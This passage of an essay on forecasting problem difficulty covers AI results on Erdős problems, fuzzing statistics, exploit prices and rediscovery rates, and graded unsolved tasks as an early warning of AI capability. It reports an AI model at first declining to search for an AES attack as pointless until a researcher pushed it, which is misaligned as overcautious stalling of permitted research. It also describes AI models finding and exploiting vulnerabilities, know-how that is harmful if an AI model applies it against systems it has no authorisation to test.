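Few solutions come with this much information. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 results in its October release. They could estimate the average computing cost of a result only very roughly, at $100 to $1,000.

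Some information has to be recorded before the problem is solved. For M23, Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* estimated that 5–10 mathematicians had made serious attempts, that an expert would need 3–12 months, and that the problem was 95–99% likely to be solvable. Nobody could reconstruct these opinions reliably after seeing the answer. Epoch AI no longer displays failed AI attempts, so forecasters who want a history of failures should also save it as they go.

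The record should state when the solution became public, so that evaluators can tell which models might have had access to it. It should also describe any human help and any earlier result that supplied most of the solution. Ordinary computing should be listed separately from the cost of running the model. Epoch AI warned that a company might solve a problem by using a month of supercomputer time on a search that an AI system had suggested. Recording only the model's cost would make such a problem look much easier than it was.

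Repeat attempts are the most urgent part, because once the solution appears, it may influence later attempts. Ten new attempts by the same model with the same budget would give a rough but useful estimate of the solve rate. If three succeeded, the 95% confidence interval would run from 7% to 65%.

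## Estimate how hard an unknown software vulnerability is to find

A vulnerability is a flaw that would let an outsider misuse a program. Unlike the problems discussed so far, the search for an unknown vulnerability starts without a problem statement, because nobody knows whether the program contains one, how many it contains or what they look like. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), quotes a range of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, and ten to a hundred times fewer after a thorough review. A thoroughly reviewed program of a million lines could therefore have from 30 to 2,000 bugs, only some of which would be vulnerabilities.

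A solve curve for this kind of search must specify whether the target is any serious flaw or a particular one. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, and a given searcher with a given budget has a 3% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.97^20, or 46%, which is the relevant figure for an attacker who needs any way in. If someone already knows of one flaw and wants to know whether this searcher will find it too, the relevant figure is 3%.

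A failed search doesn't prove that a program has no flaws, and a formal proof covers only what it verifies. In July 2017, a hacker stole $31 million from the blockchain platform Ethereum. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) reports that the flaw was in the implementation of a protocol that had passed formal verification.

### The chance that the next test finds something new

The best data come from fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds software huge numbers of random inputs and records which ones make it crash. Böhme treats the fuzzer as an ecologist catching insects at random, with each distinct kind of crash as a species. The ecologist wants to know how likely the next catch is to be a new species. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a simple estimate. If n tests triggered f₁ kinds of crash exactly once each, then

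chance that the next test reveals a new kind ≈ f₁/n.

To see why, pick any of the n tests and imagine that it came last. It would have revealed a new crash only if no other test triggered the same one, which is true of f₁ of the n tests.

Suppose a fuzzer runs 10,000 tests and triggers six kinds of crash, which occur 300, 40, 9, 2, 1 and 1 times. Two kinds occurred only once, so the next test has about a 2 in 10,000 chance of revealing a seventh kind. That chance stays the same until a new kind appears, so the fuzzer needs about 3,500 more tests (5,000 × ln 2) to have an even chance of finding one. That number of tests measures how hard the next discovery is for this fuzzer. The estimate is rough, because one more or one fewer kind that occurred only once would change the estimated chance by half.

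If every kind of crash has occurred at least twice, the formula gives an estimate of zero. That is too low, for the same reason that a run of failures doesn't prove that the solve rate is zero.

The estimate also assumes that the fuzzer's chance of triggering each crash never changes. Many modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the program and build on them, so their chances can rise during a run. And the formula counts only flaws that this fuzzer can trigger and recognise. Ablon and Bogart note that people reading code often find different flaws than fuzzers do.

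### Each new flaw costs more than the last

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, asked how many more flaws a fuzzer finds when it has more machines. They used more than four years of processor time to test almost 300 open-source programs, including 25 with known vulnerabilities. They simulated thousands of machines by dividing every time in recorded runs by two, four, eight and so on, as if a faster fuzzer had done the same work. This ignores the overhead of coordinating machines, so it overstates the benefit of adding them.

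Adding machines greatly reduced the time needed to find the same flaws. With 512 machines instead of one, the time to make 166 programs crash fell from almost six hours to less than a minute. But each doubling of the machines added only about the same number of new flaws, so finding more flaws required exponentially more machines. On the 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, a straight line fitted to the results, with the number of machines on a logarithmic scale, explained at least 97% of the variation.

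The explanation is that flaws differ enormously in how often a random test triggers them. If pᵢ is the chance that one test triggers flaw i, the expected number of flaws found in n tests is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n].

Suppose the first flaw has a chance of 1/2 on each test, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on without end.

| Tests so far | Flaws found | Further tests for an even chance of another |
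|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 10 | about 570 |
| 1,000,000 | about 20 | about 570,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | about 30 | about 570 million |

The difficulty of finding the next flaw grows in proportion to the work already done, as does the difficulty of resolving a conjecture under the rule of succession. Cotton-Barratt's log-uniform model is based on the same assumption about a single problem of unknown difficulty, and these experiments give it some support, at least for flaws within a program.

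Böhme and Falk illustrate the law with an imaginary case in which Google increases its machines a hundredfold, to 2.5 million, and finds and fixes five new critical bugs. They say an attacker with twice that many machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another. Their law seems to imply a higher chance. If a hundredfold increase yields five bugs, a doubling yields 5 × ln 2/ln 100, or about 0.75 on average, and the chance of finding at least one is about 53%.

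The law fails if only one flaw is left or if all flaws are equally easy to trigger. It was also too optimistic for some programs, such as the network tool Wireshark, where 64 machines covered no more of the code in 45 minutes than eight did. But a trend from the first hours of a search can be too pessimistic. In a three-month run on the library libxml2, code coverage suddenly began to grow faster within about the first two days.

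Known flaws are the ones somebody has already managed to find, so a forecaster can learn little about unknown flaws from a test on known ones. A fuzzer that finds known flaws twice as fast may find hardly any new ones.

### How long flaws stay hidden

When nobody has logged the tests, a forecaster can look at how long flaws went unnoticed. In a doctoral dissertation, Ozment found evidence that people were discovering flaws in the operating system OpenBSD less often over time. The decline could mean that few flaws were left, that the remaining ones were harder to find, or that fewer people were looking.

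Ablon and Bogart got rarer data from a private research group, which gave them records of 207 exploits (programs that make use of a flaw). The group had kept the underlying flaws secret at some point between 2002 and 2016. For 127 of the exploits, Ablon and Bogart could estimate how long the flaw survived before someone else found it and made it public. A quarter of these flaws became public within a year and a half, half within about five years, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Assuming that the chance of a secret flaw becoming public stays the same from year to year, they estimated an average of 6.9 years, with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 8.8.

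These times start when the group found each flaw, not when a programmer created it, so the flaws were older than the figures suggest. They also cover only flaws the group kept secret, which may be harder to find than ordinary ones. The type of flaw, the platform and whether the source code was public did not clearly predict how long a flaw survived, but the sample was too small to rule out real differences.

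In the group's records, the median time to turn a flaw into a working exploit was 22 days, and this time had no apparent connection with how long the flaw stayed secret. The records didn't include how long it took to find each flaw.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Governments that know of a secret software flaw must decide whether to use it or report it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observes that if others rediscover such flaws rarely enough and the flaws last long enough, a government review would rarely lead to reporting one. Two studies from 2017 gave very different rediscovery rates.

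Ablon and Bogart reported that outsiders found and disclosed 5.8% of the group's stockpile in a typical year and 0.9% in a typical 90-day period. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris instead counted flaws that at least two separate parties had reported to the software's maker.

| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
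| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Within three months of the first report, the share had reached 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, many times the RAND figure for 90 days.

The studies disagree partly because they cover different kinds of flaws. People who report flaws to a software maker find many kinds, while the private group chose flaws that would be useful and stay secret. Herr and colleagues cite figures from the bounty company Bugcrowd that are consistent with this. Its most severe flaws had a rediscovery rate of 16.9%, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two severity levels.

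The studies also count different events. A second report usually reaches the maker only if it arrives before the first one leads to a fix, since few people report a flaw that is already public. For some open-source projects, the second finder may have only seven days. OpenSSL's records list one discoverer for the Heartbleed flaw, although two groups found it within days of each other. Omitting second discoveries lowers the measured rediscovery rates. Other errors raise them, such as counting reports as independent when the finders shared tips or tools. The first version of *Taking Stock* also counted duplicates that Google's own testing system had generated, and removing them lowered the rates for Chrome.

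The third reason is how Ablon and Bogart calculated the 5.8%. An average survival of 6.9 years implies that about 13% of the surviving flaws become public each year, more than twice their figure. The yearly percentages included exploits that code changes had disabled and exploits whose status was unknown, while the survival analysis left both out. The 5.8% is also the median of many yearly figures, and a median is misleading when discoveries come in bursts. For periods of 30 days or less the median was zero, even though outsiders found about 40% of the exploits over the 14 years. The 13% is within the range that Herr and colleagues found for the three large products, so the two studies disagree less than their main figures suggest.

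Overlap can also help estimate how many flaws exist. If two independent teams find a and b flaws, with m in common, a simple estimate of the total is ab/m. If each team finds 40, with 15 in common, the estimate is about 107. But this assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. A program with 60 easy flaws, which each team finds half the time, and 1,000 hard ones, which each finds 1% of the time, would give the same result on average. The estimate would miss nine-tenths of the flaws.

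For the same reason, a low rediscovery rate is ambiguous. Ablon and Bogart point out that it may mean that flaws are plentiful, so two searchers seldom find the same one, or that each flaw is very hard to find. The program is easy to break into only in the first case.

### What bounties and exploit prices pay for

Software makers pay bounties for reports of flaws, and governments, brokers and criminals buy exploits. A price that sellers regularly accept gives an upper limit on difficulty, unlike an unclaimed prize in mathematics. If a team stays in business by selling exploits, its average cost per sale, including failed searches, can't be much more than the price.

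*RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (2017), a reader's notes on the RAND report, lists typical exploit prices of $50,000 to $100,000, with a few as high as $300,000. One team told Ablon and Bogart that it sold 99% of its exploits, while another said it sold about 50%. At $100,000 per sale, the first team could afford to spend up to $99,000 on each exploit and the second only about $50,000. Those sums also have to cover turning a flaw into an exploit, which costs about $7,000 if it takes 22 days at the $10,000 a month used earlier for a specialist's time.

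Finding the flaw may have cost far less than this limit. Ablon and Bogart write in their RAND report that the buyer often decides the price, regardless of how long the flaw took to find. They conclude that most of the price reflects an exploit's usefulness and scarcity rather than labour. They mention reports that the FBI paid about $1 million for a way into a single iPhone when it urgently wanted one.

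Secrecy also affects a flaw's price. Herr and colleagues write that malicious buyers almost always pay more than the software's maker, sometimes much more, so the same flaw can have two prices on the same day. A flaw's value also depends on how long it is expected to last. If access to a system is worth $20,000 a year to a buyer, a flaw expected to last 6.9 years is worth $138,000 and one expected to last a year is worth $20,000, even if both were equally hard to find.

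Bounties usually go only to the first person to report a flaw, so competition distorts them as a measure of difficulty, as it does prizes. Changes over time in what one buyer pays for one kind of flaw are more informative than differences between buyers, but the price may rise simply because the buyer's needs have changed.

### What AI did to these measures

Age, rediscovery and price all reflect searches by people and their tools up to about 2017, so they may not indicate how hard a bug is to find with newer tools. A security researcher quoted by Böhme and Falk pointed out that a bug's difficulty isn't fixed, because a better fuzzer can cut the effort of finding it by orders of magnitude.

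Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software it tried. It adds that models now find so many bugs that people struggle to check and fix them all. A flaw's age is therefore a weaker guide than before to how hard it is to find, though neither statement gives a solve rate per dollar. If AI raised the hazard rate in the RAND data tenfold, the average survival time would fall from 6.9 years to about eight months.

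The clearest measured case is a flaw in a design rather than in code. HAWK is a method for signing digital messages, designed to be secure against quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in about 60 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from one Anthropic researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) confirms the finding from the designers' side. According to Ivezic, the designers withdrew HAWK the day after the announcement.

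For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected work to recover a key fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 steps to 2^38. Larger versions were still impractical to break, but would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended.

A forecaster who applied the rule of succession to the two years of review would have given HAWK a 0.3% chance of being broken in any particular 60 hours. But calendar time is a poor measure of effort here, because many copies of the model worked in parallel and nobody recorded how many hours the reviewers had spent. Surviving two years of review was also not strong evidence of security. Anthropic notes that several candidates in an earlier standardisation effort turned out to be insecure, and that one of them, SIKE, could be broken in an hour on a laptop.

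Earlier researchers had proved that an attack on HAWK would be possible if anyone could efficiently find a certain hidden symmetry in its mathematics, but they left open whether anyone could. This was a better clue to the difficulty than HAWK's age because it replaced a vague search for a weakness with a specific problem, which Mythos Preview solved. One copy of the model had rejected the idea as infeasible before another made it work, so a single attempt might have failed.

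The $100,000 figure is the cost of a successful search and doesn't include failed ones. Anthropic says it later looked for weaknesses in other schemes and found some, but it doesn't say how many searches found nothing.

Anthropic's second result also involved a model that failed at first because it didn't try. AES is the most widely used cipher for encrypting data, and cryptographers study weakened versions of it with fewer rounds of scrambling. At first the model refused to look for a better attack, on the grounds that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. After a researcher told it to look for new ideas, it found an attack on a seven-round version that was 200 to 800 times faster than the best known attack. The result doesn't affect the full ten-round cipher.

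The AES result was also much harder to check than the HAWK result. A computer can confirm the HAWK attack by running it from start to finish. The AES attack is far too slow to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in an idea the model had developed in a week. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), an outside commentary, calls the two results very different in quality, which is a reason not to average them.

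AI also changes what rediscovery means. If a thousand people run the same model on the same program, they will often find the same flaws. Each find is a real rediscovery for a government trying to keep a flaw secret, but the thousand searches together may provide little more evidence of how many flaws exist than one search would.

### Benchmarks without an answer key

Testers can calculate what percentage of old, known flaws an AI agent finds, but the model may have read about those flaws, and such tests measure an easier kind of discovery. Testing on flaws that nobody has found yet avoids both problems, but it can't give a percentage score because nobody knows how many flaws there are. Testers can instead report the number of confirmed new flaws per dollar and the amount spent on programs where the agent found none.

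Ciphers are easier to score, because the best published attack gives a baseline. Anthropic and academics at three universities built CryptanalysisBench, which packages many ciphers so that others can test models on them. On a weakened version of the cipher LEA, for example, the best published attack needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour. Improvements like this are milestones, so they have the same weakness as records in mathematics. We may learn little about the full cipher from a large gain on a weakened one.

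### Estimate for one method and one budget

A forecaster can still make a useful estimate by specifying the searcher, the budget, the version of the program and how severe a flaw must be to count. Once these are set, the Good–Turing method works for AI agents as well as fuzzers, treating each complete run as one test.

Suppose a team runs the same AI agent 20 times on one version of a library, starting fresh each time with a $500 limit per run. Reviewers confirm nine serious flaws. Five turned up in several runs and four in only one. The next run should find about 4/20, or 0.2, new flaws on average. Four more runs would have about a 55% chance of finding at least one, so the next flaw's difficulty for this agent is about $2,000, plus the cost of review.

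If the 20 runs had found nothing, the upper limit on the solve rate would be about 14% per run. That would be reassuring about this agent with a $500 budget, but not about a different agent or one with $50,000 to spend. The team could test whether the estimate applies to other agents by giving a second agent the same budget. The estimate would gain some support if the second agent found mostly the same nine flaws, but nine different ones would show that the first agent's results were a poor guide to what others could find.

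The estimate also goes out of date quickly. Each new release of the library can add or remove flaws, and each new model has its own discovery curve, so either one calls for new runs.

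## Combine the evidence: a worked estimate

In August 2026, Erdős problem 1 had been open for 95 years, and GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture within weeks. The problem is a good test of the whole procedure because its history is well documented and the answer is now known.

### The problem as it stood

A set of whole numbers has distinct subset sums if no two different selections of its members have the same total. For example, the 16 possible selections from {3, 5, 6, 7}, counting the empty one, have 16 different totals between 0 and 21. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} also qualifies, but its largest member is 8 instead of 7. Erdős asked how small the largest member, N, can be in a set of n numbers, and conjectured that it is always at least c × 2ⁿ for some positive constant c.

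Adamczewski and Bloom date the question to 1931, when Erdős was 18, and think it was probably the oldest of his problems still open. Hasratyan and Ruszinkó (2026) report in *New approaches to the Erdős Distinct Subset Sums Problem* that he offered $500 for a proof or a disproof.

People had attacked the problem from two directions. Some built economical sets. Powers of two give N = 0.5 × 2ⁿ, a construction that John Conway and Richard Guy proposed in 1968 brings this down to about 0.25 × 2ⁿ, and Tom Bohman reached 0.22002 × 2ⁿ in 1998. Others proved lower limits on N. One argument gives each member a plus or minus sign at random and adds them up. If all subset sums differ, the 2ⁿ possible totals are at least 2 apart, so they must be widely spread. Their average square equals the sum of the squares of the members, which gives

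nN² ≥ a₁² + … + aₙ² ≥ (4ⁿ − 1)/3.

N is therefore at least about 0.58 × 2ⁿ/√n. *Some Remarks on the Erdős Distinct Subset Sums Problem* (Steinerberger, 2022) lists the improvements to the constant in this bound, from 0.25 by Erdős and Leo Moser in the 1950s to 0.80 by Dubroff, Fox and Xu in 2021. None removed the √n. For a set of 100 numbers, the largest number in the best construction was 2.8 times the proven minimum, and for 10,000 numbers it was 28 times.

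Nobody seems to have polled mathematicians about the answer. *Variations on the Erdős distinct-sums problem* (2021) calls the statement a famous conjecture, which suggests people leaned towards believing it. Steinerberger treated it as an open question and showed that the signed totals of any set with a much smaller N would have to follow a bell curve very closely.

### Fix the question, then start from age and effort

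The solver is everyone working on the problem, including AI systems, and the budget is one year from 2 August 2026. A proof or disproof counts if specialists accept it or Lean verifies it. Requiring Lean verification would make the problem harder. Epoch AI notes that the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

Anyone who reconstructs a forecast after learning the answer is likely to be influenced by it. The inputs should therefore be facts that were available at the time, or guesses whose effect on the result is easy to see.

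The continuous form of the rule of succession gives a problem that has been open for 95 years a 1/(95 + 1), or 1.0%, chance of being solved in the next year. To estimate the chance from effort instead, suppose that the dozen or so known contributions took four months each and that failed attempts took nine times as much work as those contributions, for a total of 40 person-years. If people add one person-year of work each year, Cotton-Barratt's log-uniform model, with an upper limit of 100,000 person-years, gives a 0.3% chance of a solution in the next year.

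These two figures describe the same long failure in different units, so they should not be multiplied or added. A value between them, 0.6% a year, is a reasonable starting point for people working without AI. The unclaimed $500 prize doesn't change this estimate, because it implies only that the problem would take half a day or more.

### Add the machines' record

This starting figure needs correcting for AI. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced on 1 August that its unreleased Astra model had made ten mathematical advances, including solutions to three Erdős problems. Bloom said AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of the highest calibre. If it solved four, and the 68 he chose for FrontierMath Erdős are the rest of that group, AI solved four of 72 problems in the first seven months of 2026. That is four solutions in 42 problem-years, or 9.5% a year.

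Bloom picked these problems because they looked hard, so the 9.5% already allows for the typical age, past effort and prize money in the group. Lowering it just because problem 1 is old would count that evidence twice. The estimate should change only to reflect how problem 1 differs from the others. It is older than most, has probably had more attempts, and carries a prize, which many of the others don't.

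Suppose that each of these three facts, taken alone, would justify multiplying the rate by 2/3. Applying all three would multiply it by 0.30, but that assumes that they are independent. Old problems accumulate attempts, and famous ones attract prizes. If k proxies have errors of the same size, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, then together they are worth

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent proxies. With three proxies and a correlation of 0.8, the result is 1.15. The right factor is (2/3)^1.15, or 0.63, which is about twice the naive one.

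### Adjust for a false statement, partial results and opinion

A false conjecture may be easier to settle than a true one if most people have been trying to prove it, as they had with the unit-distance conjecture. Let q be the chance that problem 1 is false, let q₀ be the average for the group, and suppose that AI settles false statements r times as fast as true ones. The adjustment is

(1 + (r − 1)q)/(1 + (r − 1)q₀).

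With r = 3, q = 30% and q₀ = 20%, the rate rises by a factor of 1.14. All three values are guesses. The value of r seems too high, because it implies that 43% of solutions would be disproofs, whereas Leech and colleagues found that only 21% of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release were counterexamples. However, some of the general proofs in that release also refuted conjectures.

The partial results don't justify changing the rate further. No lower bound had removed the √n, no construction had pushed N below every constant multiple of 2ⁿ, and most of the other problems in the group were similarly stuck. Expert opinion doesn't change the rate either. Bloom's view that the problem is hard is already in the base rate, because he chose the comparison group, and Erdős's view is partly reflected in his prize, which is one of the three proxies. One user of Bloom's website had also marked the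 problem as difficult, but that adds little to Bloom's own judgement.

| Step | Change | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI's record on comparable problems | 4 solved in 42 problem-years | 9.5% |
| Older, more studied, carries a prize | × 0.63 | 6.0% |
| May be false | × 1.14 | 6.8% |
| Partial results | none | 6.8% |
| Expert opinion | none | 6.8% |
| People working without AI | + 0.6 points | 7.4% |

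The chance of a solution within a year is 1 − e^(−0.074), or about 7%. If the rate stayed constant, the difficulty would be a little over nine years.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Low and high values | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI's rate on comparable problems | 3.5% and 21% | 3% to 15% |
| Correlation between the three proxies | 0 and 1 | 4% to 8% |
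| Chance that the conjecture is false | 10% and 50% | 6% to 9% |
| Rate for people without AI | 0.3% and 1.0% | 7% to 8% |

The forecast depends far more on AI's rate than on anything else, and the lowest and highest estimates of that rate come from the same four solutions. Starting the clock in January 2025 gives 3.5%. Starting it on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced the unit-distance result, gives 21%, assuming the other three solutions came later and leaving out the unit-distance result because it set the starting date. Ninety-five years of history barely affect the forecast, so finding out when AI systems began to attempt such problems would be more useful than refining the estimate of past human effort.

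### What happened

GPT-6 Astra's disproof appeared on 1 September, so an event forecast at 7% probability happened in the first month. The model used linear algebra to build a sequence of matrices, which gave sets in which N is smaller than any chosen fraction of 2ⁿ. The proof does not establish how large the sets must be. Notik (2026) reports in *Positive Dual Certificates for Real Separated Subset Sums* that someone has since made part of the argument explicit. The smallest example so far that beats Bohman's constant has 1,701 members, the largest of which has 512 digits. Exact values of the smallest possible N are known only for sets of up to ten numbers, so calculations on small sets could hardly have provided evidence for the answer.

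The 7% forecast has a logarithmic score of 2.6, compared with 4.6 for the 1% forecast based on age alone (lower is better). Someone who had trusted the two methods equally should now put about 87% of their trust in the first, because it gave the event seven times as much probability. But the outcome can't show that 7% was the right number. Events with a true probability of 7% happen about one time in 14, and a forecast of 50% would have scored better still.

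The rest of the group is a much stronger test. At 9.5% a year, one or two of Bloom's 68 conjectures should have been resolved by 29 October, and even at 21% only three or four. The tally for Adamczewski and Bloom's collection was 17. Many of these came from a single OpenAI release, so they count as fewer than 17 independent results, but the assumed rate was still clearly much too low. It was based on the first seven months of 2026, which were not typical of the months that followed.

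The disproof also made a related problem easier. Erdős and András Sárközy had asked a similar question about sets whose subset sums never include three evenly spaced numbers, with 3ⁿ in place of 2ⁿ. Costa (2026) settled it that September in *A negative answer to the Erdős-Sárkőzy question* by combining the new construction with base-three arithmetic. He found the connection with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had resolved none of Bloom's 68 conjectures. Forecasters should therefore revise their estimate for a problem as soon as someone solves a related one.

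### A case that is still open

The smallest possible N for sets of 11 numbers is unknown. Notik's preprint, dated October 2026, lists exact values only for sets of up to ten numbers. Conway and Guy's set shows that N can be 594, and a lower-limit formula in the preprint gives 526, so the answer must be one of the 69 whole numbers from 526 to 594.

This question's difficulty is easier to estimate than the conjecture's. The question certainly has an answer that a large enough computer search would find, so the estimate needs no adjustment for a false or impossible statement. Earlier cases also provide a base rate. W. F. Lunnon had settled sets of up to eight numbers by 1988, others settled nine by 2003, and P. W. Dyson settled ten in 2025. Two new values in 38 years is a rate of about 5% a year.

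Each extra number makes the search larger, but computers are getting faster and AI agents now write much of the software. If the net effect is to triple the rate, the chance of an answer within a year is 15%. A factor between 1 and 10 gives a chance between 5% and 41%, so the adjustment for AI is again the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing Dyson's running time would help narrow the range, because we could use it to estimate roughly how much computing the next case needs.

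### Graded tasks as an early warning

Evaluators can use estimates like these to build a set of unsolved tasks that gives notice of a capability before it arrives. Suppose they want to know in advance when AI will be able to solve major open problems on its own. They choose ten tasks at each of three levels:

- Level 1: neglected conjectures about integer sequences
- Level 2: obscure Erdős problems
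- Level 3: famous problems like those Bloom selected.

Suppose that a new generation of models appears every four months, and that the solve rate on tasks of a given difficulty rises over successive generations from 0.5% to 1.5%, 5%, 15%, 40% and 70%. Today's model solves 40% of Level 1 tasks, 5% of Level 2 and 0.5% of Level 3. The evaluators fear a model that solves 40% of Level 3 tasks, which is four generations, or 16 months, away. Safeguards take eight months to prepare, so the evaluators will sound the alarm when a model solves at least two of the ten Level 2 tasks.

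The table gives the chance that each generation sets off the alarm, depending on how hard the Level 2 tasks really are.

| Generation | Graded correctly | Rated too hard (really Level 1) | Rated too easy (really Level 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 9% | 95% | 0.1% |
| In 4 months | 46% | nearly 100% | 1% |
| In 8 months | 95% | nearly 100% | 9% |
| In 12 months | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 46% |
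| In 16 months | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 95% |

If the tasks are rated correctly, the alarm will almost certainly sound in time. If they are rated too easy, it will probably sound in the same four months that the feared model arrives, or only shortly before, which leaves no time to prepare. If they are rated too hard, it sounds today, 16 months ahead. The organisation may then spend money on safeguards it doesn't yet need, and its staff may ignore the next alarm.

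Misgrading a few tasks can also make the alarm less reliable. If three of the ten Level 2 tasks are really Level 1, the chance of a false alarm today rises from 9% to 49%. If three are really Level 3, the chance of an alarm in eight months falls only from 95% to 86%. Grading tasks too high is the greater danger under this rule because two successes are enough to trigger the alarm. Requiring three successes would cut the 49% chance of a false alarm to 17%, but with correct grades it would also lower the chance of an alarm in eight months from 95% to 83%.

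Grading problems by age makes this error likely. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Liam Price obtained a solution to an Erdős problem from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. Prominent mathematicians had failed to solve the problem, so evaluators who went by its age and reputation would have put it at Level 3.

When a model solves one high-level task, the task may have been misgraded or the model may be better than evaluators thought. To find out which, they can run an older model on the same task and the new model on the others at that level. If the older model also succeeds, that would suggest the grade was wrong. Problem 1 might have looked misgraded on 1 September, but real progress became the better explanation as other solutions followed by the end of October. Tasks at each level should also come from unrelated topics, so that one new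 idea, like the one Costa reused, doesn't count as two successes.

### Keep a record that someone can score

The example below records the forecast for sets of 11 numbers in a form that another person can score without asking its author.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date of forecast | 5 December 2026 |
| Question | Will anyone determine the smallest possible largest member of an 11-number set with distinct subset sums? |
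| Status | Open; exact values known up to ten numbers (Notik, October 2026) |
| Solver | Anyone, with or without AI |
| Deadline | 5 December 2027 |
| What counts | A public value with a proof or a description of an exhaustive search, and no known error at the deadline |
| Probability | 15% (range 5% to 41%) |
| Difficulty | About four years, at a constant rate |
| Main inputs | Two new values in 38 years; a factor of 3 for AI and faster computers (range 1 to 10) |
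| What would change it | The running time of the ten-number search; a faster algorithm |
| Score | −ln(0.15) = 1.9 if yes; −ln(0.85) = 0.16 if no |

The standard for a solution has to match the one used to calculate the base rate. Notik points out that nobody has refereed Dyson's result for ten numbers and that it has no certificate that others could check. If solutions had to include a certificate, that result would not count, leaving one new value in 38 years and halving the base rate.

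If new evidence arrives, the forecaster should add a dated line with the new probability and leave the old one in place. If someone turns out to have found the answer before 5 December 2026, the entry is void, because the problem was not open when the forecast was made.
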